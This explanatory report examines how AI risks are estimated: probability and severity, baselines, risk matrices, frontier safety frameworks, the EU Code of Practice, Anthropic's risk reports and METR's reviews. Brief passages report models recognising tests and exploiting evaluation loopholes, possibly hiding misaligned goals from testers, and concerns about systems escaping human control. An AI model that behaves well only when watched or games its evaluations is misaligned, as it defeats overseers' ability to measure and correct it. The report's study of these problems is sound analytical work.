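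Evaluators can test jailbreaks and other dangerous requests separately. If they run 10,000 tests on a topic that comes up in one real conversation in 1,000 and find no harm, the upper bound for that topic is about 300 harms a week instead of 300,000. Targeted testing is much more informative than random testing if evaluators know which topics are dangerous.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 300 million clean tests would give a very low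 upper bound, but that bound would not apply to real use.

Testing can't show how often some harms will occur. Nobody can repeat the coming year 10,000 times and count how often someone uses an AI model to build a biological weapon, so estimates of that probability have to come from modelling the steps involved or from expert judgement.

### How bad is a harm?

Assessors who agree on the number of harms may still disagree about their severity. Some harms are intangible. When a chatbot provider leaks a user's messages, the user may lose no money but fear what strangers will do with the messages, and may stop asking the chatbot about medical problems. Severity can also depend on who judges it. A laptop that holds the only copies of family photographs might sell for €200, but its owner might refuse €5,000 for it. Some effects are also hard to trace. A program that scores job applicants may affect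 the families of the people it rejects, and few providers could follow all of these effects.

Assessors often convert harms into money so that they can add them up. This works fairly well for damaged property but less well for harm to free expression or democracy. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts still sometimes award money for violations of such rights. Gil Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court awarded one person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a country outside the EU.

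Assessors can agree about what happened and still report different amounts of harm. Suppose a leak exposes the conversations of two million people. One assessor values the harm at €400 per person, for a total of €800 million. Another uses what those people would have paid to prevent the leak, an average of €5 each, and gets €10 million. A third counts only the money that criminals then steal, which might be €1 million.

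Assessors can avoid prices by ranking harms instead. The Official Journal of the European Union's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table* sorts injuries into four levels. A superficial cut is level 1, a cut on the body over 10 cm long that needs stitches is level 2, a cut to an artery in the neck is level 3, and a cut to the aorta is level 4. Gil Gasiola and colleagues suggest that assessors could rank interference with rights in a similar way. Court rulings could help, because a judge who decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two, at least for that case.

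Ranking the levels of harm by severity is enough to compare two systems if one causes at least as many harms at every level. Otherwise, assessors need to know how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose one system causes 30 harms at level 1 and another causes a single harm at level 3. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the first system scores 30 points and the second scores 3, so the first is worse. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the first still scores 30 but the second scores 100, so the second is worse. Assessors can't tell from the ranking which scale is right, so if they want a total, they have to decide how to weigh the levels.

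### How do probability and severity combine?

The most familiar way to combine the two is expected harm:

Expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × its severity) + (probability of outcome 2 × its severity) + …

The sum covers every possible outcome. Gil Gasiola and colleagues compare this reading of "combination" with three others. Two examples show how much the choice of reading matters.

The first is an AI system that controls safety valves in a chemical plant. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs €2 billion, so the expected harm is €2 million a year. The system saves €30 million a year in energy. Safeguards that cost €0.5 million a year would cut the risk by 90%.

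The second is a shopping assistant. Each year it has a 95% chance of making a pricing error that costs customers €4 million in total, so the expected harm is €3.8 million. It saves customers €20 million a year. Safeguards that cost €5 million a year would halve the risk.

A regulator can leave each system alone, impose duties on its provider or ban it. These options correspond to the AI Act's minimal, high and unacceptable risk. The regulator could apply any of these rules:

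- **Expected harm:** impose duties above €1 million a year and ban the system above €100 million.
- **Severity first:** look at the worst harm before estimating any probability. Ban a system that could cause over €1 billion of harm at once, leave it alone if it could not cause €10 million, and calculate the expected harm for the rest.
- **Probability first:** leave a system alone if the harm has less than a 1% chance of happening in a year, and calculate the expected harm for the rest.
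- **Balancing:** also consider the benefits of the system, how much regulation would reduce the harm and what regulation would cost. In a simple version, the regulator picks the option with the lowest total cost.

| Reading | Plant controller | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | High risk | High risk |
| Severity first | Unacceptable | Minimal risk |
| Probability first | Minimal risk | High risk |
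| Balancing | High risk | Minimal risk |

No two readings give the same result for both systems. Under balancing, duties on the plant controller cost €0.5 million and leave €0.2 million of expected harm. This total of €0.7 million is better than accepting €2 million of harm or losing €30 million of benefits. Duties on the shopping assistant would cost more than all the harm it causes.

The order of the steps matters because the first step removes some systems from further examination. Under the probability-first rule, nobody would calculate how much damage an accident at the plant might do, which is a weakness if the worst outcomes are rare. The severity-first rule saves the effort of estimating probabilities for systems that could do little damage.

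Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act combines the severity-first and balancing approaches. For example, it generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, however likely harm is in a given case. But it makes exceptions for some purposes, which suggests that benefits count too. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Gil Gasiola and colleagues object to relying on expected harm alone.

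The severity-first reading describes the Act well, but it still requires some judgment of probability. Almost any system could contribute to a disaster through enough unlikely steps. For example, an email assistant might misdirect a message that starts a war. An assessor has to rule out such implausible scenarios before identifying the worst harm, and two assessors may disagree about which scenarios are implausible.

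Even a single document can use more than one reading of the definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the "expected harm" from known misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is low. This claim combines probability and severity. The report also argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", which is a claim about probability alone.

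### Compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the amount a system adds to a baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the baseline for an AI model could be what humans can do, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. An assessor who changes the baseline can change the estimate of marginal risk without learning anything new about the model.

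Marginal risk is often the more useful measure. If a new model only repeats what cheap tools already offer, restricting it will prevent little harm. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, since researchers can compare people who use the model with people who don't. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 deaths a year from heart attacks and two from shark attacks, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year and one more shark attack death every ten years.

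The choice of baseline matters most when several companies offer similar models. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI. With one capable model available, they carry out 301. Each further model adds one attack, because most criminals who want AI help already have it. With ten models, they carry out 310.

| Question about one of the ten models | Attacks per year |
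|---|---|
| How many does it add to the other nine? | 1 |
| How many would it add if it were the only model? | 201 |
| What is its equal share of the total increase? | 21 |
| How many do all ten add together? | 210 |

Each company can truthfully report that its model adds one attack to what would happen anyway. A regulator who added up the ten reports would count ten extra attacks, although the models together cause 210. Comparing each model with a world without AI overcounts instead, since the ten reports would then add up to 2,010. Only the equal shares of 21 attacks each add up to the right total, but no company could prevent 21 attacks by withdrawing its model alone.

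Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

A competitor baseline works much less well for accidents. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. Harmful medical advice also increases with the number of people who use a careless model, even if a rival's model is just as careless. A similar model adds little risk only if it mostly gives the same people another way to do the same thing.

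Even for deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues doubt that models are perfect substitutes. Criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it hard to switch. They may also get further by combining two models than by using either alone.

One developer's marginal risk can be a smaller share of the total when the total is high, as a forum debate titled *Marginal risk is BS* shows. One participant argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers with independent probabilities of 80%. If these are chances of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. With chances of 1% each, however, one developer adds about a third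 of the total, as the first participant expected.

Baselines also change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare new models with the riskiest ones already available, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each release raises the risk by 5%, the risk will be about 2.7 times as high after 20 releases. Comparing every model with the technology of 2023 would show the increase.

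Despite these problems, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Overall risk is the right quantity to consider, but OpenAI may struggle to check whether it meets these conditions because companies know little about one another's safeguards.

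Anthropic has gone further by dropping what it describes as an earlier commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever others did. The May 2025 version of its policy already allowed an exception if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In return, it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

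Every leading developer can make the argument about pausing at the same time, even though the argument may be correct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a version of this problem in which companies include their rivals' expected future models in the baseline, and each may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Publishing both the absolute and the marginal figure would not solve this, but it would show the public how large the total risk had become.

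### Risk hacking

All these choices give providers room for the risk hacking that Gil Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Here is how a provider and a cautious critic might each assess the assistant from the start of this section:

| Choice | Provider | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Harm in one conversation | Harm in a year of use |
| Estimate from 10,000 clean tests | Observed frequency | 95% upper bound |
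| Severity | Money that users lose | Money, distress and loss of privacy |
| Combination | Probability first | Severity first |
| Baseline | Similar models from competitors | A world without AI |

The true number of serious harms is 520 a year. The provider reports a risk of zero and the critic reports up to 15.6 million, though both follow the definition.

The AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as employment decisions and credit scoring, that normally make a system high-risk. But Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that don't materially influence a decision. Providers initially decide for themselves whether the exception applies. A company whose tool suggests marks for school exams might claim it on the grounds that the teacher always decides, even if teachers accept 95% of the tool's suggestions.

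The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give practical examples to make such judgements more uniform. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The firm also reports that the main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, which leaves time to settle on a method.

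Gil Gasiola and colleagues see no single correct interpretation of probability, so they propose requiring estimates under several. This would make it harder to hide an unfavourable figure and would show when the choice of interpretation matters. Suppose a small firm uses a translation tool 20,000 times a year, and 10,000 tests have found no serious errors. The three methods give zero, two and at most six serious errors a year. If six would be acceptable, the firm doesn't need to decide which method is right. For the assistant with a billion conversations a week, the same methods give anything from zero to 300,000 harms a week, so the tests cannot establish whether the risk is acceptable.

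The remedy has limits. Several estimates based on the same unrepresentative tests will all be wrong in the same direction, and small companies may struggle to pay for the extra work. Most importantly, a regulator still has to decide what to do when the estimates disagree. If one low estimate is enough to avoid the high-risk category, providers can keep choosing the reading that suits them, but the category will include a great many harmless systems if one high estimate is enough to enter it.

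The proposal would therefore work better if regulators chose the readings and the decision rule before providers ran any tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a useful standard for such rules: evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

EU product safety law comes closer to this. Earlier guidelines told inspectors who were unsure of a severity or probability to move it one level up and down and see whether the risk level changed. If it changed easily, they could choose the higher level as a precaution. Since December 2024, the European Commission has made its criteria for assessing product risks binding. However, those criteria are applied by national authorities, which have no product to sell. The Commission also allows different criteria for interests such as the environment and public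 security, because a scale designed for injuries does not fit them.

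## Do AI developers measure risk or something else?

Developers mostly measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. They describe this procedure in frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. By late 2025, twelve had done so and six had not, according to Stelling and colleagues.

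### From threshold to safeguard

Suppose a company worries that its next model will help criminals break into hospital networks. (The company and its figures are imaginary, as are the other worked examples in this section unless a source is named.) It might proceed as follows:

1. Staff write down how the harm could happen. In their scenario, a gang with little expertise uses the model to get into a hospital's network and lock its files.
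2. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. Here it is the ability to break into a well-defended network without an expert's help.
3. They build a test in which the model attacks 50 simulated networks, and they decide that 30 successes count as reaching the threshold. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and give it good tools, because a determined criminal would look for ways to do the same.
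4. If the model succeeds 30 times, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for attacks and better security against theft of the model itself.
5. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.
6. After release, staff watch for misuse and repeat the test as the model and its tools improve.

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 followed much the same order, with the trial of written attack plans as one of the tests.

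Each step takes judgement, even when the threshold contains numbers. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if it causes "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeps up that pace for several months. If that progress took 20 weeks in 2024, the model would have to bring about a new generation every four weeks. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, but its staff must still decide which later improvements are as large. They must also decide how long "several months" is, and at four weeks per generation, a choice between two and six months changes the requirement from two new generations to six.

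Stelling and colleagues single out this threshold for being partly quantitative. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving numbers in their thresholds. Companies typically use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. If AI help raised novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 5% to 7%, evaluators might disagree about whether that was meaningful.

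### Why a capability is not yet a risk

A capability test describes a hazard, not a risk, because it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use the ability or succeed with it.

Suppose two companies each have a model that breaks into 30 of the 50 simulated networks. Either model would raise a gang's chance of shutting down a hospital from 1% to 3% per attempt. One company gives access only to vetted security researchers and expects one criminal attempt every hundred years. The other lets anyone download its model and expects five attempts a year.

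| | Vetted researchers only | Anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Criminal attempts per year | 0.01 | 5 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Extra hospital shutdowns per year | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The downloadable model adds 500 times as much risk, and no test of the two models would reveal the difference.

Risk can also change while the model stays the same. If stolen passwords became cheaper and the number of attempts doubled, the downloadable model would add 0.2 shutdowns a year and still score 30. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring such outside changes, including attackers' growing skills.

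Safeguards reduce risk only where they are turned on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025 but left them off for contractors' chats until April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than the general public to include a would-be attacker, but anyone who used Anthropic's published safeguards to estimate the residual risk would have assumed that the filters covered those chats.

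### The case for testing capabilities

Developers have good reason to rely on capabilities, because they can test a model quickly. A risk estimate also needs figures for attempts, successes and damage, and there are usually no past cases to count. If one analyst expects 0.1 attempts a year and another expects ten, their risk estimates will differ by a factor of 100, but they can still agree that the model broke into 30 networks. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, not as the main basis for decisions.

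The methods are weakest for AI systems that might escape human control. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to do so. Companies test their models for misalignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Without a way to measure the risk, a developer can't show that it is small.

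The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, treats the choice of baseline as an open question in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It adds that deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits requires public debate.

A company that sets a capability threshold has already partly decided how much risk to accept. Suppose a downloadable model that can break into 25 networks would add 0.07 hospital shutdowns a year. If the company sets its threshold at 30 networks, it accepts those 0.07 shutdowns without extra safeguards, even if no one has calculated them. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that doesn't state how much risk it will accept still reveals a limit through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders will struggle to examine that limit.

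### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four groups of criteria.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best practices combined |
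|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion. This score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, the group closest to estimating risk. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but they would find much less to copy in risk analysis.

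No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios or set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of jailbreak attempts to succeed. Without such figures, a company cannot show that its safeguards reduce the risk to a level it accepts.

Companies can also change their thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

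These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document. Anthropic scored about twice as much as the median company, but this does not mean that its models pose half the risk. A company may have better practices than it publishes, or it may break its promises. It would also get credit for a threshold far too high to be useful. SaferAI, which ran the assessment, discloses that it helped G42, which came third with 24%, to write its framework.

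### A score from 1 to 64

The chip maker NVIDIA comes closer than most to combining probability and severity. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe its method, which gives each hazard a score:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for harms that are permanent, sudden, hidden or random. The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

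Here is how the method would score two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault in a plant's control system causes an explosion that kills 200 people | 1 (very low) | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
| A video game often freezes for some players | 4 (high) | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 16 |

The scores match because this formula defines severity by how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, and ignores the number of victims and the cost of the damage. The frequency scale also compresses large differences, so a hazard with a high probability counts four times as much as one with a very low probability, even if it happens a million times as often.

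Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score of a single risk gives little insight, and that scores are useful for comparing models and types of risk. A score may help an engineer notice that a hidden fault deserves more attention than an obvious one. But the examples of the explosion and the frozen game show that scores can also make comparisons misleading.

The document also includes a sample entry in which safeguards reduce the risk of disinformation from 49 to 5. No combination of points gives 49, since the highest possible score below 64 is 48. The entry is part of a template, so the 49 may only be a placeholder.

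### What newer versions changed

Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

In other ways Anthropic has moved closer to estimating risk, because it now publishes risk reports in which it argues directly about how likely catastrophic harm is. But it changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, so a difference in their conclusions could come from a different model or a different threshold.

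One of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms was that Google DeepMind mostly used a single level of danger. Google DeepMind addressed this by adding lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades average the judgements of seven outside experts. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

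A threshold can be quantitative without corresponding to a known level of risk. For example, a company might set a threshold at a model breaking into 30 of 50 networks, but someone still has to estimate how many hospital shutdowns that implies. Without that estimate, the company cannot say how much more risk it accepts if it raises the threshold to 35.

An earlier paper, Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), identified six measurement challenges and proposed ways to make the frameworks more valid and reliable. A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a model breaks into about 30 simulated networks each time the test is run, the test is reliable, but it would not be valid if those networks were much easier to attack than real ones.

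### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than most company frameworks. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part about systemic risk, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that only about five to 15 developers would have to follow the rules it covers.

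Before releasing a model, signatories must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm. They test the model and gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. They then build a risk model from the scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

This sounds like a full risk estimate, but the Code allows answers in very different forms. The table gives an example of each form and shows how much a reader could calculate from it.

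| Format | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" | Whether the risk ranks above or below others on the same scale |
| Qualitative matrix | "Unlikely", "high impact" | The rank of the probability and the rank of the severity |
| Quantitative matrix | 0.1–1% a year, €10–100 million | Expected harm of between €10,000 and €1 million a year |
| Probability distribution | 0.5% chance a year of losing over €10 million, 0.1% of losing over €100 million, and so on | The whole risk curve |

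A company could be using a permitted format whether it reports its risk as "moderate" or publishes a full risk curve. But the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, so a regulator could object to a one-word answer when better methods exist.

Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates, so the Code partly accepts the developers' case. However, each signatory must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, using criteria it proposes itself. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had properly established this link between tiers and acceptable risk.

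Signatories must apply the criteria with a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements to the model and the failure of safeguards. Suppose the dangerous tier begins at 30 networks. If evaluators think their test may have missed five successes and better tools could add five more before the next test, they should act when the model reaches 20.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

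The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's effect will depend heavily on whether the AI Office accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate of a catastrophic risk.

### What goes wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating. Many industries use risk matrices because they are quick to fill in and easy to read. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

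Take the simplest possible matrix, in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the dividing line is at 0.5.

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Probability below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 is rated "medium", while one with a probability and severity of 0.55 is rated "high". But the "medium" risk has an expected harm of 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the "high" one, so an organisation that dealt with "high" risks first would start with the one with less expected harm. People who give extra weight to severe harms, as Kaplan and Garrick would allow, have even more reason to object to this ranking.

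The matrix correctly ranks every "high" risk above every "low" one, since high risks have an expected harm above 0.25 and low risks have one below it. It is unreliable for "medium" risks, whose expected harm ranges from almost zero to 0.5.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common, as is often the case. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is then "medium", with an expected harm of 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.37 and a severity of 0.38 is "low", with an expected harm of 0.14. Every "low" risk in this example has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so reversing the ratings would make them more accurate.

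Even with numerical bands, which the EU's Code allows, a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with less expected harm. Suppose one row covers probabilities of 0.1% to 1%, the next covers 1% to 10%, and a single severity band covers losses of €10 million to €100 million. A 1.1% chance of losing €11 million then gets a higher rating than a 0.9% chance of losing €90 million, although the expected harm is €121,000 for the first and €810,000 for the second.

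Numerical bands at least show the reader how wide the range is. The simplest remedy is to publish the estimates next to the matrix. An assessor who has no estimates, only an impression that something is "unlikely", can still use the matrix to help sort the obvious cases, but shouldn't use it to decide which of two similar risks to deal with first.

### A risk that Anthropic calls "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers models up to 15 July 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", without giving a number. In February the company had called this risk "very low", according to The Next Web. The change of wording shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but the wording alone doesn't show whether it has doubled or grown tenfold.

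The same problem arises inside Anthropic's argument for rating severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely", which rests on four claims. Anthropic says that experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". It says that experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how it trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

The combined strength of these claims depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, and evidence for "unlikely" would by itself lower it to 20%, while evidence for "somewhat unlikely" would lower it to 35%. Four independent pieces of evidence, two of each kind, would together lower it to about 2%. But if all four relied on the same assumption, for example that a misaligned model could not hide its goals from testers, the probability might stay near 20%. People also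 interpret these terms differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

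Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers and the company therefore agreed on the word but gave different reasons for it, a difference that a single rating doesn't show. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument gets weaker with each new model.

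METR also reviewed Anthropic's ratings of the risk from automated AI research. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

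METR and Anthropic found it easier to agree that the risk was low than to agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold, which complicates the developers' case for capability thresholds. This is partly because "low" is vague. Two people might both accept the word even if one puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 and the other at one in 500, a difference of a factor of 200. A threshold requires a yes or no answer, so it makes disagreements visible.

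Outsiders have little chance of settling such disagreements themselves. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

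A probability range would reveal very little about Anthropic's research methods, which the company has a legitimate reason to keep secret. If its August report had put the chance of a catastrophe in the following year between one in 50,000 and one in 200, competitors would have learned nothing about how to train a model. The range would have been wide and open to challenge, but METR could have said which end it found more plausible, and readers of the next report could have seen how much the estimate had changed.

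## How is a quantitative model of an AI risk built?

To estimate harm, a quantitative risk model adds what a capability test leaves out: how many people would misuse an AI model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks, published a method for building such models in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

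1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, of what an AI model can do.
5. Estimate how AI with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

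### The basic calculation

For each scenario, the researchers multiply four factors:

Expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack 50 companies a year. (The figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) To succeed, a group must get into a company's network, take control of it and lock the files. The probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is 20 × 50 × 0.1 × $1 million = $100 million a year.

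Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

The 0.4 is therefore the chance that a group takes control once it is inside. The chance of both getting in and taking control is 0.2. An expert who gave 0.2 for the second step would count the first step twice and halve the estimate to $50 million.

Now suppose the groups start using AI. There are 30 of them, each makes 60 attempts, the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and each successful attempt causes $1.2 million in damage. The expected damage rises to about $389 million.

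| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Annual damage if only this factor changed | Share of the increase (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | $150 million | 30% |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | $120 million | 13% |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | $180 million | 43% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | $120 million | 13% |
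| All four | $100 million | $389 million | 3.9 | | |

Each of the four changes alone would less than double the damage, but together they nearly quadruple it. The separate increases add up to only $170 million, while the combined increase is $289 million, because the higher success rate also applies to the additional groups and attempts.

Murray and colleagues divide the total increase among the factors using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. The share for the probability of success is 0.588 ÷ 1.358, or 43%.

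### Scenarios and a baseline

For the real models, SaferAI's researchers described each attack by its attacker, target and method. Their example categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, different from one another and likely to become worse with AI. These range from amateurs tricking companies into paying false invoices to a leading state's spies stealing weapon designs. The others are data theft with bought passwords, password theft for resale, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

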